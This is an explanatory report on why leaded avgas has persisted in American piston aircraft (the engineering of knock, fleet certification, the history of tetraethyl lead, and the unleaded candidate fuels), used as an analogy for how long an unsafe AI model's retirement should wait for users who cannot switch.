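# Phasing out leaded aviation fuel and retiring unsafe AI models when some users cannot switch

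## What are leaded avgas and legacy AI deployments?

Aviation gasoline (avgas) is the fuel that small piston-engine aircraft burn. The standard grade still contains tetraethyl lead (TEL), a toxic compound that refiners add in small amounts to stop the fuel exploding in the cylinder at the wrong moment. The United States phased TEL out of car fuel decades ago. Avgas is the country's only transport fuel that still contains it, according to the *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation.

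Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models also withdraw old products that people still use. A legacy AI deployment is any software or working habit that relies on an older version of a model after newer ones have come out. Some users can change versions in an afternoon, while others cannot do so yet, or at all. How closely this resembles the case of leaded avgas depends on how engines and models work, and on what people mean when they say they cannot switch.

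### Knock, octane and lead

A piston engine turns fuel into motion inside a cylinder, a metal tube with a piston sliding in it. *Aircraft Systems*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook for pilots, describes the four strokes that most light aircraft engines use. First, the piston moves down and draws in a mixture of fuel and air. It then moves back up and squeezes the mixture. A spark lights the mixture, the pressure jumps, and the hot gas drives the piston down, which turns the crankshaft and propeller. Finally, the piston rises again and pushes the burnt gas out. Even at a fairly low engine speed, this cycle repeats several hundred times a minute.

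How much power comes out depends on the pressure. The National Academies' *Options for Reducing Lead Emissions from Piston-Engine Aircraft* (2021), a study that Congress ordered from the country's main scientific advisory body, gives the relation for a four-stroke engine:

P = p × V × N / 120

Here P is the power in watts, p the average effective pressure on the pistons in pascals, V the volume that the pistons sweep in cubic metres, and N the engine speed in revolutions per minute. The 120 appears because a minute has sixty seconds and each cylinder fires once every two revolutions. Larger cylinders would also raise the power, but they add weight, which is a particular problem in aircraft, so designers raised the pressure. One way to do this is to increase the compression ratio, which is the volume above the piston at the bottom of its stroke divided by the volume at the top. Another is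 to add a supercharger or turbocharger, which pumps denser air into the cylinder.

Higher pressure heats the fuel mixture, which can cause knock, also called detonation. In normal combustion, the flame starts at the spark plugs and moves across the chamber until it has used up the mixture, so the pressure builds smoothly. The expanding gas compresses the mixture the flame has not yet reached, called the end gas. Knock happens when the end gas stays hot enough for long enough to ignite by itself, almost all at once. The FAA warns pilots that the resulting temperatures and pressures can quickly break a piston, cylinder or valve, while milder knock causes overheating, rough running or a loss of power. Knock is most likely at high power settings and in steep climbs that leave the cylinders with too little cooling air. Engine failure just after takeoff leaves a pilot fewer options than a driver,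 who can pull over. The FAA lists fuel of a lower grade than the manufacturer specified as a common cause of knock.

A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock. Laboratories run the fuel in a test engine and compare it with blends of isooctane, which resists knock well and counts as 100, and heptane, which knocks readily and counts as 0. A fuel rated 94 resists knock as well as a blend that is 94 percent isooctane. A higher rating allows a designer to use more compression, but it does not mean the fuel contains more energy. An engine designed with that compression then needs fuel with at least that rating, while an engine that needs only 80 octane can also burn 100 safely.

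TEL raises the rating cheaply. Its molecule is a lead atom bound to four ethyl groups, small hydrocarbon pieces that let the lead dissolve in petrol, and the heat of the cylinder breaks it apart. Chemists took decades to work out what the freed lead does next. *Some Concepts of Knock and Antiknock Action* (1955) traced knock to very fast reactions among fragments of hydrogen and oxygen in the mixture before it burns. TEL slows these reactions, probably by deactivating the fragments, but the paper could not determine whether the active substance was metallic lead or lead oxide. *The Mode of Action of Tetraethyllead and Supplemental Antiknock Agents* (Graiff, 1966) examined the exhaust of an engine turned by an outside motor and favoured the oxide, in the form of a "fog" of fine particles in the end gas. Slowing the reactions gives the ordinary flame time to arrive before the end gas can explode.

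Removing the TEL from standard avgas would lower its octane by about six points, to roughly 94, according to the National Academies. Lead also reduces valve wear. Without an additive, lead would build up on spark plugs and other parts, so refiners add ethylene dibromide, which helps carry it out with the exhaust.

### The fuel and the fleet

The standard grade is 100LL, short for "100-octane low lead". The specification from the standards body ASTM International requires between 0.28 and 0.56 grams of lead per litre. "Low" is relative to older avgas, which could contain up to 1.12 grams per litre.

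Lead can permanently harm children's brain development, and the World Health Organization knows of no safe level in the blood. Lead does not break down, so new emissions add to old ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) has formally determined that lead from aircraft that burn leaded fuel contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health.

In summer 2026, the FAA estimated that the American fleet had about 222,000 registered aircraft with spark-ignition piston engines, 175,000 of them actively flying. The fleet burned about 180 million gallons of 100LL in 2023, or about 1,000 gallons for each active aircraft. American motorists used about 400 million gallons of petrol a day in 2019, more than twice what the piston fleet burned in all of 2023.

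Most of these aircraft carry between two and ten people, and their average age is over 45 years, according to the EPA. Airliners burn jet fuel, which has no lead. People fly piston aircraft for pleasure, but also to train pilots, dust crops, move patients and supply remote settlements.

Estimates of how many piston aircraft need 100-octane fuel vary. In 2011 the FAA examined nearly 2,700 certification data sheets covering 189,415 aircraft. By that count, which the National Academies reviewed, about 43 percent of the fleet required 100 octane and 57 percent could use 94. This may overstate the need for 100 octane, because many aircraft certified since the early 1970s list only 100LL, the only avgas on sale, though their engines are probably older designs first approved for 80 or 91 octane. Swift Fuels, which sells an unleaded 94-octane avgas and so has an interest in the answer, estimated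 that about 68 percent of the fleet could use its fuel. The National Academies report also describes the aircraft that need high octane as roughly a quarter of the fleet, but they are the most heavily used and burn more than half of all avgas.

Applied to today's 175,000 active aircraft, these estimates imply that between about 44,000 and 75,000 need the high-octane fuel. The high figure counts aircraft whose paperwork requires it, and the low one is probably closer to the number whose engines need it. Owners must still follow the paperwork, because the FAA certifies each type of aircraft and engine to run on the fuel that the manufacturer named. To use another, an owner usually needs either an amended certificate from the manufacturer or a supplemental type certificate (STC), which is the FAA's approval of a change to a certified aircraft or engine.

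### Four ways of using an AI model

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Training sets the weights. Each release is fixed, and developers call it a model version or snapshot. Who can switch a version off depends mostly on where the file is stored.

With a hosted model, the file stays on the provider's computers. A customer's program sends a request over the network, specifying a version of the model, and receives a reply. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announces withdrawals on its *Deprecations* page, which lists dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 as well as undated names that refer to a particular snapshot. A program that requests a dated version keeps getting it until the provider stops serving it, and then gets an error message. Because no customer holds a copy, the provider can withdraw a version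 from every customer at once.

Some customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as a firm's past correspondence. Each fine-tuned version serves one customer, who cannot keep it running if the provider shuts it down. OpenAI runs a fine-tuned version only as long as it keeps the base model.

Many people use a model without knowing it because a company has built one into a product, such as a customer-service line or office software. Often the product sends each request to a hosted model, which the model's provider can shut off and the product's maker can replace without the user having any say. Other products store the model on the device. The product's maker can then remove the model only through an update, and if the device never goes online, only its owner can turn it off.

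An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run. Its maker can take down the original download and stop releasing improvements, but cannot control the copies people already have. Each user decides when to stop running their copy, and there may be thousands of users in many countries.

No one can shut off leaded avgas the way an AI provider can shut off a model it hosts. If the FAA banned 100LL tomorrow, the fuel already in airport tanks would still work, and inspectors would have to enforce the ban. The closest equivalent to a shutoff would be closing the one company that supplies TEL to the American market, and even that would only run stocks down over time.

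On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop serving gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11 and recommended a newer model in its place. Providers call the announcement the deprecation and the December date the retirement, or shutdown, after which requests to that version go unanswered. The six months in between are the notice period, whose length each provider sets by its own rules. Migration is the work customers do in that time to move their software and habits to another model, and the word is also used for moving an aircraft to another fuel. OpenAI also labels some models "legacy", meaning that it no longer updates them and that users should expect a deprecation at some point.

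### What "cannot migrate" and "unsafe" can mean

An aircraft owner or a software customer who claims to be unable to switch may be describing any of three situations.

Users may be unable to switch because no substitute exists. In 2021 the National Academies knew of no unleaded fuel for the aircraft that need high octane. The FAA has since concluded that a drop-in replacement, a fuel that fully meets the old specification and requires no changes by users, is not feasible. One obstacle is that the specification requires a minimum amount of lead. OpenAI scheduled its Sora 2 video models for shutdown on September 24, 2026, and named no replacement. Other companies make video models, but a customer whose software worked only with OpenAI would in effect have had no substitute.

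In other cases a substitute exists, but the user lacks permission to use it or cannot afford it. Much of the aviation problem is now of this kind. Three high-octane unleaded fuels were at various stages of development and sale in summer 2026. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) explains that an owner generally needs a supplemental type certificate (STC) specific to both the fuel and the aircraft, and usually has to buy it from the fuel's producer. In early 2025 one of the 100-octane unleaded fuels was on sale at two American airports and another at three. In a July 2024 price comparison, even the unleaded 94-octane fuel cost an average of 68 cents a gallon more than 100LL. Some old aircraft would need new tests from a manufacturer that has gone out of business. An AI counterpart would be a hospital that has to check any new model version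 before its doctors may rely on it, or a small firm that can no longer pay the programmer who set up its system.

In the third situation, the user could switch but hasn't. A pilot may keep buying 100LL out of habit even though the aircraft is approved for 94-octane unleaded fuel and the airport sells it at the same price. A company may have had its provider's emails for six months without changing any code. A firm deadline may be enough to get either of them to switch. But the three situations can be hard to tell apart from outside, and users who have only put off the work have good reason to claim that switching is impossible.

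"Unsafe" is also ambiguous, because a product can endanger its user or other people. Leaded avgas protects the people on board by keeping the engine from knocking, but it harms people on the ground, including mechanics, refuellers and children who live near the airport. A fuel with too little octane for the same aircraft would endanger the people on board instead. AI models can also endanger either group. A model that feeds a distressed person's delusions endangers its user, while a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers endangers patients who have never used it. Users can sometimes knowingly accept a risk to themselves but not on behalf of strangers, so their dependence on a product is a weaker reason to delay retiring it when it endangers others.

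If an AI model's provider or a regulator has found it unsafe, how long, if at all, should its withdrawal be delayed for users who cannot yet switch to another model?

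## Why did aviation keep lead after cars gave it up?

American cars and piston aircraft both began using leaded fuel in the 1920s because lead was the cheapest way to stop engine knock. The United States banned leaded fuel for road use in 1996, but most piston aircraft still burn it. The reasons are partly technical, but have more to do with how quickly owners replaced their machines, how much fuel they bought, and the catalytic converters that only cars had to carry.

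### Lead enters the fuel

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered on December 9, 1921, that tetraethyl lead (TEL) stopped an engine from knocking. About one part in 1,300 by weight was enough, and the company could patent this use. By 1923 motorists were asking for leaded petrol by its brand name, Ethyl, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *tetraethyl lead gasoline*.

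Undiluted tetraethyl lead (TEL) was deadly to make. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that in October 1924 it killed seven workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey and put 33 in hospital, and at least twelve more people died at two other sites. Public-health scientists, including Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson, objected that there were safer ways to prevent engine knock. The industry insisted that TEL was the only additive it could use, according to the historian Bill Kovarik in *Charles F. Kettering and the Development of Tetraethyl Lead*. Kovarik notes in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that the critics gave no specifics about the alternatives, and nobody settled the dispute. In 1926 the US Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public. Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained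 lead.

The FAA's transition plan gives 1921 as the year lead entered avgas too. That is almost certainly a mistake for the year of the discovery, which came only three weeks before the end of 1921. *Investigation of Reduced TEL Content in Commercial 100LL Avgas* (Wilkinson, 2010), a study for a research body of the oil and vehicle industries, puts the start in the late 1920s. Aviation did not depend on lead at first. A US Army specification for 80-octane fuel mentioned TEL by 1930, but the National Academies point out that virtually every aircraft of the time could run on 80-octane fuel with or without it.

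Aviation came to depend on lead with the combat aircraft of the 1930s. Designers used higher compression and superchargers in the engines, and refiners used tetraethyl lead (TEL) to make fuels of 100 and even 115 octane for them. Later versions of the Rolls-Royce Merlin, which powered the Spitfire fighter, needed 100-octane fuel. The German and British governments both secured supplies of TEL. The German chemical company IG Farben obtained a licence to make it in 1935, and Britain had a new plant running by September 1940.

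Airlines soon adopted the same kind of engine because it let them carry heavier loads farther and higher. By 1954 most avgas contained lead. The grade for the most powerful engines could contain up to 4.6 millilitres of TEL per gallon, more than twice 100LL's current limit of 2.0.

During the 1960s most airlines and air forces, the biggest buyers of avgas, changed to turbine engines, which burn jet fuel. The remaining small aircraft used too little avgas to support several grades, each with its own tanks and trucks. By 1972 the market had settled on 100LL, which all of these aircraft could use, without a regulator having to order it.

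The General Aviation AvGas Coalition (2010), an alliance of pilots', manufacturers' and oil companies' associations, credits the industry with halving the lead in avgas, and in one passage describes this as a response to the EPA's first air-quality standard for lead. That standard dates from 1978, six years after 100LL ("low lead") had taken over, according to the National Academies. Wilkinson connects the new grade with the environmental concerns of the 1970s, and it contained less lead than the older 100-octane fuels. But the lead limit rose for low-powered aircraft, whose engines needed hardly any lead. The old 80-octane grade could contain at most 0.14 grams of lead per litre, while 100LL may contain up to 0.56, four times as much.

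### How cars gave lead up

Cars began to give up leaded petrol because of efforts to reduce smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to make deep cuts in carbon monoxide and other exhaust gases, and from the 1975 model year most of them did so with a catalytic converter. This is a canister in the exhaust pipe with a thin coating of platinum or similar metals inside. The hot gases react on the metal and leave as mostly carbon dioxide and water. Lead from the fuel settles on the metal and blocks it, so a car with a converter needs unleaded petrol.

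The EPA required larger filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. It also required new cars to have filler necks too narrow for leaded pump nozzles, because leaded fuel was cheaper and drivers were tempted to use it. Demand then shifted from leaded to unleaded petrol as new cars replaced old ones.

The EPA also cut the lead in the petrol that older cars still used. It issued its first limits in 1973 and tightened them in steps. By late 1982 refiners could use an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. The limit fell to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986.

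Modern refineries could make high-octane ingredients from crude oil, but some small, old ones had little to replace lead with, so from 1982 the EPA let refineries trade rights to use lead. For example, a refinery that made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter under the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon had the right to use 110 million grams of lead. If it used only 80 million, it could sell the right to use the other 30 million. From 1985 refiners could also save unused rights and use them up to the end of 1987. Total lead use followed the EPA's schedule fairly closely, while the refineries that had the most difficulty switching got more time and had to pay their competitors for it.

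Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from the beginning of 1996. *Ethyl lead gas history* says it was off the American market by 1986, but a little remained on sale after the 0.1-gram limit of that year. Owners of older cars therefore had more than twenty years in which both leaded and unleaded fuel were available.

American lead emissions fell from 74,000 tons in 1980 to 2,000 tons in 2008, according to EPA totals given by the AvGas Coalition. Avgas accounted for about 550 tons a year in 2010, less than one percent of the 1980 total, so regulators had little reason to start with aircraft while cars still burned leaded fuel. As other emissions fell, aircraft became one of the largest remaining sources without burning any more fuel than before.

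### The valve seats that relied on lead

Unleaded petrol could damage the exhaust valves of some cars even when it had the right octane. An exhaust valve closes against a ring in the cylinder head called the valve seat, which in many older engines was plain cast iron. Lead deposits cushioned the contact between them. Without these deposits, the hot surfaces can weld together at tiny points and tear apart when the valve opens. The valve gradually sinks into the seat until it no longer closes properly.

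Carmakers dealt with this in new engines by hardening the valve seats. For older engines, the EPA's main concession was keeping a leaded grade on sale, and it chose 0.1 grams partly because that seemed to be enough to protect the valves. Farmers still worried about tractors, which run for hours under heavy load, and in 1985 Congress ordered tests of farm engines. Some engines with soft seats did wear quickly on unleaded fuel when they ran fast under load, but the small amount of lead still allowed largely protected them. Britain ended general sales of leaded petrol in January 2000, and filling stations instead offered a "lead replacement petrol" with other additives for old cars. Sales dwindled, and most stations had dropped it by 2003.

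Aircraft engines run at high power for much longer than most car engines, so the farm tests are the more relevant precedent. *Aircraft Field Experience with Automotive Gasoline in the United States* (1989) provides direct evidence from aviation, drawing on FAA records and a survey of owners whose aircraft had engines rated for 80-octane fuel. There were fewer reports of accidents, incidents and mechanical trouble with unleaded car petrol than with 100LL. These counts depend on how many aircraft use each fuel and how diligently their owners report problems, and they cover only low-compression engines. They are still evidence against the idea that every aircraft engine needs lead for its valves.

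Engine manufacturers disagree about lead's role in valve lubrication. The National Academies report that Lycoming requires a particular oil additive with unleaded avgas, and that Rotax, whose engines run on car petrol, recommends using some 100LL occasionally. Continental says its engines do not depend on lead for valve lubrication.

### Two fleets compared

By the mid-1970s, carmakers had a solution for new engines and a tolerable one for old engines. Airports lacked most of the conditions that made these solutions work on the roads.

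| | American cars | American piston aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| New machines a year | About 10 million in the late 1970s | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Time to replace the fleet at that rate | A little over 10 years | About 170 years |
| Changing to a different fuel | The owner decides | The owner needs FAA approval |
| Engine failure | Usually a stop at the roadside | A forced landing |
| Fuel sold in 2019 | About 400 million gallons a day | About half a million gallons a day |
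| Equipment that lead ruins | Catalytic converter | None that the law requires |

The main reason was probably that aircraft are replaced much more slowly than cars. Carmakers could leave old engines alone and wait for them to go out of use. A change that affected only new aircraft models would take longer to reach the whole fleet than powered flight has existed, so any phase-out has to deal with the engines already in service.

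Those engines are certified for specific fuels. When Schlickenmaier, Stone and Atwood (2011) compiled the FAA's fleet count for *Aviation Fuels Research Reciprocating Engine Aircraft Fleet Fuel Distribution Report*, they found no table linking aircraft to approved fuels, so someone had to read the certification data sheets one at a time. The first 502 sheets covered 84 percent of the aircraft, and the other 16 percent required 2,162 more. Cessna accounted for 74,258 of the aircraft, while 48 manufacturers accounted for just one each. Approving a new fuel for the common types therefore reaches most owners quickly, but the cost per aircraft rises steeply for the rest.

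Only 0.4 percent of the aircraft had a data sheet that approved an unleaded fuel, though that figure leaves out later approvals. From the early 1980s, owners bought some 62,000 supplemental type certificates that allowed their aircraft to burn car petrol, mainly because it was cheaper. This option later became much less available because refiners began to blend ethanol into almost all car petrol. Ethanol attracts water, corrodes fuel systems and can separate out in an aircraft's tank. By 2025, just 172 American airports sold ethanol-free petrol, according to the National Academies.

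The small market also discouraged a second fuel in other ways. Busy filling stations could afford separate tanks for leaded and unleaded petrol for twenty years, but many airports have only one avgas tank. Fewer than a tenth of North America's roughly 120 petrol refineries make 100LL. Annual avgas sales fell from 468 million gallons in 1981 to 197 million in 2019, which made each new investment harder to recover. In the comments on the opinion piece *Aviation fuel and the 70/30 mantra*, Misegades (2013), an advocate of car petrol for aircraft, argued that airports overestimated the cost of another fuel system, expecting to pay $100,000 or more when suppliers offered self-service ones for well under $50,000. Even at the lower price, an airport that sells a few thousand gallons a month would wait years to get its money back.

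The AvGas Coalition emphasized safety most, pointing out that a failing aircraft engine also endangers people under the flight path. This danger is a strong reason to thoroughly test a new fuel for high-compression engines, but it does little to justify leaded fuel in aircraft that the FAA originally certified for 80 octane.

The law also gave regulators less power over aviation fuel than over road fuel. The EPA could set lead limits for road fuel itself. For aircraft, it must first find that the emissions endanger health, then consult the FAA on engine emission standards, which must not reduce safety. The President can veto a standard that the Secretary of Transportation considers hazardous to aircraft. The FAA writes a rule for the fuel only after these steps. Aircraft also had no catalytic converters to protect from lead, so no one needed unleaded avgas by a particular date until Congress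 set a deadline of 2030 for most of the country.

### The 30 percent that burns 70 percent

People discussing leaded avgas often say that about 30 percent of piston aircraft need 100-octane fuel and that those aircraft burn about 70 percent of the avgas. These figures are of obscure origin, but they are the main argument against settling for a lower-octane unleaded fuel that most of the fleet could already use.

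The claim that 30 percent of the fleet uses 70 percent of the leaded fuel appears in two parts in statements from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). *Avgas (100LL) Alternatives*, an AOPA policy brief dated August 9, 2006, says, without giving a calculation, that an unleaded 91-octane fuel could replace only about 30 percent of the 100LL that Americans consume, leaving 70 percent for aircraft that need more octane. In March 2008, AOPA warned that removing lead without a suitable alternative would be catastrophic for 30 percent of the fleet. When the National Academies used the 70 percent figure in 2021, they cited a 2010 AOPA statement. The claim may well be older than any of these. Misegades (2010), in *Misconceptions about the 100LL replacement conundrum*, complained that the aviation press had repeated it for almost a decade and that nobody knew exactly where it came from.

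Other estimates are similar. At a 2009 forum, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association estimated that 20 percent of the fleet used 50 to 60 percent of the fuel. A reader of Misegades' 2013 article described a spreadsheet, based on FAA data and some assumptions, that gave a split of 67 to 33. The AvGas Coalition put the share of aircraft that could not use lower-octane fuel at 34 percent, or about 57,000, and said they flew a high proportion of all hours. More recently, Flying's *What’s Being Done About the Growing Movement Toward Unleaded Avgas?* put the share of fuel at 60 to 70 percent, while Flying's *GAMA Hosts Pre-Brief on Life After EPA’s Ruling on Leaded Aviation Fuel* applied the 70 percent to flight hours. Hours and gallons are different measures, so at least one version of the claim probably changed as people repeated it.

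Critics have mostly disputed how many aircraft can switch fuels. Misegades cited a study of the aircraft registry that found more than 80 percent of piston aircraft could run on car petrol. This differs from the FAA's figures partly because the study counted different aircraft. According to General Aviation News (2012), it included about 33,000 homebuilt aircraft and treated them all as able to use car petrol because no certificate names their fuel, though it acknowledged that some have powerful engines that need 100LL. Schlickenmaier and colleagues counted only aircraft with standard or light-sport certificates. Even if a larger share of aircraft can switch, that does not show how much fuel they burn.

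A short calculation shows what the split requires. If a share *s* of the aircraft burns a share *f* of the fuel, the average aircraft in that group burns this many times as much as the average aircraft outside it:

r = [f / (1 − f)] × [(1 − s) / s]

If 30% of aircraft burn 70% of the fuel, each of them burns on average about 5.4 times as much as each of the others. With today's 175,000 active aircraft and 180 million gallons a year, 52,500 aircraft would burn about 2,400 gallons each and the other 122,500 about 440 each. The manufacturers' estimate implies a ratio between 4 and 6, and the reader's spreadsheet implies about 4.

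Annual fuel use is hours flown multiplied by gallons per hour, so an aircraft that flies 2.3 times as many hours as another and burns 2.3 times as much fuel per hour uses about five times as much in a year. The high-octane group includes most twin-engine aircraft and many aircraft that businesses fly often, while many simpler aircraft belong to people who fly at weekends. The general pattern is therefore believable, although nobody seems to have published a proper derivation of the 30 and 70 percent figures. A range of 20 to 35 percent of aircraft and 50 to 70 percent of fuel would be a fairer summary of the evidence.

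The owners who can switch most easily would remove the least lead by doing so, which greatly limits what a partial switch can achieve. The National Academies started from 468 tons of lead a year and assumed that every aircraft able to use 94-octane unleaded fuel did so. If those aircraft burned fuel in proportion to their numbers, emissions would fall by 267 to 318 tons. If AOPA is right that the other aircraft burn 70 percent of the fuel, emissions would fall by only about 140 tons.

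The tonnage of lead emitted is only a rough guide to harm, because a training aircraft that circles over a neighbourhood all day may expose more children than a twin-engine plane flying high between cities. The share of customers who rely on an AI model can also be a poor guide to how much it is used. If a provider keeps an unsafe model running for the five percent of customers who cannot leave, those customers may account for most of the model's requests.

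### Could aviation have avoided it?

Aviation kept lead because part of the fleet needed it for technical reasons and because the will to remove it from another part was lacking. Trade associations have tended to give only the first reason, and advocates of car petrol tend to give only the second.

Schlickenmaier and colleagues found that 36.6 percent of aircraft were certified for 80 octane. These aircraft never needed 100LL and burn leaded fuel because airports sell it. There was also an intermediate option, a 91-octane grade that refiners can make without lead. Graham Warwick reported in the trade publication FlightGlobal that the standards body removed the specification in 1968 and later revived it as a fallback. The Experimental Aircraft Association, a group for recreational flyers and builders, estimated that more than 90 percent of the fleet could use the fuel safely, including engines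 of up to 180 horsepower without modification. That is far above the FAA's figure of 57 percent for a 94-octane fuel. The association led the revival, which is a reason for caution about its estimate, but the FAA's count is based on paperwork that probably overstates the need for octane.

A high-compression engine physically needs high-octane fuel, and its owner can reduce that need only by accepting less power or paying for a different engine. Either option would have been absurd for a fighter in 1940. For private aircraft in the 1970s, high compression was a commercial choice, because a larger engine with lower compression can deliver the same power but weighs more. The average age of the fleet suggests that a typical aircraft dates from that decade, when carmakers were already redesigning their engines for unleaded fuel.

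Aircraft makers had a reasonable excuse for staying with leaded fuel because nobody sold an unleaded avgas to design for. Aviation Week's *New Cessna Singles Spark Unleaded Fuel Development* reported that when Cessna resumed building small single-engine aircraft in the 1990s, it chose engines that could run on unleaded 82-octane fuel. A specification for such a fuel followed, but as of 2008 no refiner had committed to producing it. Refiners saw too few buyers to justify a new grade, and aircraft buyers gained nothing from an engine's ability to run on a fuel nobody made.

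Aircraft owners' dependence on 100LL does not seem to fully explain why aviation kept so much lead, because refiners also passed up a lower-lead fuel that owners could have used without changing anything. In 2011 the standards body approved 100VLL ("very low lead"), which has a maximum lead content about a fifth below that of 100LL. The FAA accepted it for every aircraft that uses 100LL. Pilots would not need new certificates, airports would not need new tanks, and the National Academies estimated that a complete switch would remove about 92 tons of lead a year. As of their 2021 report, no refiner was selling it, perhaps because it requires more expensive ingredients and tighter control of the blend, and nothing obliged refiners to make it.

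Finding another way to prevent knock in the most demanding engines has proved hard, but a large part of the fleet came to depend on leaded fuel because of decisions by engine designers, refiners and airports, and regulators never forced them to reconsider. Someone who bought a second-hand Cessna in 1995 made none of those decisions, yet would be unable to fly if 100LL disappeared tomorrow. That is a good argument for giving such owners time and help, but a much weaker one for excusing the companies that could have given them another fuel.

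## Why has an unleaded replacement taken more than thirty years?

The FAA began looking for an unleaded replacement for 100LL in the early 1990s, but about 3,200 American airports still sold the leaded fuel in summer 2026. For most of that time, nobody had an unleaded fuel that could prevent knock in the most demanding engines. One unleaded fuel has had FAA approval for nearly every piston aeroplane since September 2022, but only four airports sell it. The delay since 2022 has largely different causes from the earlier one.

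### The search for 100 octane without lead

*Ongoing Research into High Octane Unleaded Avgas* (Ferrara and Atwood, 1993) describes early work at the FAA's Technical Center. Researchers there compared engine performance, tested additives that raise octane, surveyed the materials in aircraft fuel systems, and studied how aging and water affect fuel. A usable avgas must prevent knock, vaporize on a cold morning without boiling in the fuel lines at altitude, keep for months in a tank, and leave seals intact.

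Lead raises octane in such small amounts that it hardly affects the fuel's other properties. Without lead, chemists can add more aromatics, which are ring-shaped hydrocarbons such as toluene, or ethers, whose molecules contain oxygen, but either may have to make up a large share of the fuel. Aromatics are good solvents and can swell rubber or soften paint, while ethers hold less energy per gallon than ordinary petrol.

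A fuel can reach 100 octane in the laboratory and still knock sooner than 100LL in a full-size aircraft engine. Laboratories rate avgas twice, with a lean mixture to represent cruising and with a rich mixture under boost to represent takeoff. Engineers therefore also test the fuel in a full-size engine, thinning the mixture or raising the intake pressure until light knock begins.

The Coordinating Research Council's *Research Results Unleaded High Octane Aviation Gasoline* (2010) describes one large search for a replacement. The council, which the oil and vehicle-equipment industries support, oversaw the evaluation of 279 experimental fuels and engine tests of nearly 80 unleaded blends. The FAA lists its own reports on full-size engine tests of 30 blends in 2004 and 47 in 2008, which are probably the same tests.

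In 2012 a committee of regulators, manufacturers, fuel producers and pilots' groups concluded that nobody had found an unleaded fuel that met the 100LL specification, worked in the engines and suited existing tanks and pipes. The committee thought the industry would probably have switched already if one had been available. On its advice, the FAA set up the Piston Aviation Fuels Initiative (PAFI), a government test programme, in 2014 to find an unleaded fuel for the whole fleet. PAFI tested various chemistries and concluded that no feasible unleaded fuel would both meet the 100LL specification and suit every engine.

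This is the basis for the FAA's view that a drop-in replacement is not feasible. Jet fuel producers can blend synthetic ingredients into petroleum jet fuel and still meet the ordinary specification, so airlines don't have to change anything. Avgas producers cannot do the same without lead, because the 100LL specification requires it. The FAA's view is therefore partly true by definition. It does not rule out an unleaded fuel that works in every engine under a new specification, but someone would have to approve that fuel for each type of aircraft and check it against everything it touches.

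### Fuel for the less demanding engines

An unleaded fuel for low-compression engines was available much earlier. According to *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2* (Papaefstathiou, 2026), a post on a pilot's personal blog, the small Swedish company Hjelmco Oil began distributing an unleaded avgas nationally in 1981. In 1991 it introduced another grade, 91/96UL, which it has sold at about seventy Swedish airports. Lycoming, one of the two main American makers of aircraft engines, added 91/96UL to its list of approved fuels in 1995. The list covers engines from the families that power most training aircraft.

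Swift Fuels has sold its 94-octane unleaded fuel, UL94, in the United States since 2015, and airports are still adding it. Boulder, Colorado, added it in summer 2026, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Boulder Adds UL94 Under Transition Plan*.

Lower-octane unleaded fuels suit low-compression engines, which gain nothing from the extra octane in 100LL. High-compression and turbocharged engines running on these fuels may knock destructively at full power, especially on a hot day.

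Some of these engines could use lower-octane fuel after modification. Mechanics can set the spark to fire later, which lowers peak pressure, or fit pistons that compress the mixture less. Either change usually reduces power, so the aircraft may need a longer runway or have to carry less. Mechanics can also install a system that cools the mixture by spraying an anti-detonation liquid into the engine, but it adds weight and has to work during takeoff, when a failure is most dangerous. Owners can also replace the engine with a diesel that burns jet fuel, but this is a major alteration to an old aircraft.

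### Two routes to approval

A company with a new fuel can apply for an STC or go through fleet authorization, a newer process that Congress ordered in 2018. The FAA can attach an approved model list to an STC, so that a single approval covers many types of aircraft and engine.

| | STC | Fleet authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the testing | The applicant, which keeps the data | The FAA, with advice from manufacturers and fuel distributors |
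| Standard for aircraft | Each listed model must meet FAA rules on the new fuel, but need not perform as it did on 100LL | The FAA decides which models can operate safely on the fuel |
| Pipes, trucks and storage tanks | Outside the FAA's review | Part of the testing |
| Fuel specification | An industry consensus standard, or the applicant's own if the FAA accepts it | An industry consensus standard |
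| Aircraft covered | Those with type certificates | Can also include light-sport aircraft, and provides data for owners of experimental ones |

Whichever approval route the fuel takes, each aircraft needs at least a new label by the fuel filler, a supplement to its handbook and a logbook entry. For most aircraft, a mechanic has to do this.

The STC route lets a company start selling sooner, but it leaves airports and distributors to find out whether the fuel could damage their equipment. Fleet authorization covers that question but has been much slower. The FAA didn't publish its policy for the process until March 2023, according to its *Building an Unleaded Future by 2030*. As of summer 2026, the agency expected to complete its first authorizations in 2027, nine years after Congress asked for an alternative to the traditional process.

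### The three candidates

**G100UL** comes from General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI), an Oklahoma company. In September 2022 the FAA issued GAMI an STC that covers every spark-ignition piston engine in the agency's database and nearly every aeroplane. Papaefstathiou describes this as approval for the entire piston fleet, but the FAA was still working on approval for helicopters in summer 2026. The FAA accepted GAMI's own specification for the fuel, but G100UL has no industry consensus standard. Total production has passed a million gallons, or about two days of national avgas use. Two airports in California, one in Mississippi and one in Texas sold it in summer 2026, and Papaefstathiou still counted four in November.

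**100R**, Swift's high-octane fuel, first received FAA approval in September 2024, for one Lycoming engine model in two versions of the Cessna 172, a common training aircraft. It received an industry production specification a year later. In July 2026 the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframe models to the approval, as Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*. The FAA's transition plan, published the same month, still listed part of the aeroplane expansion as in progress.

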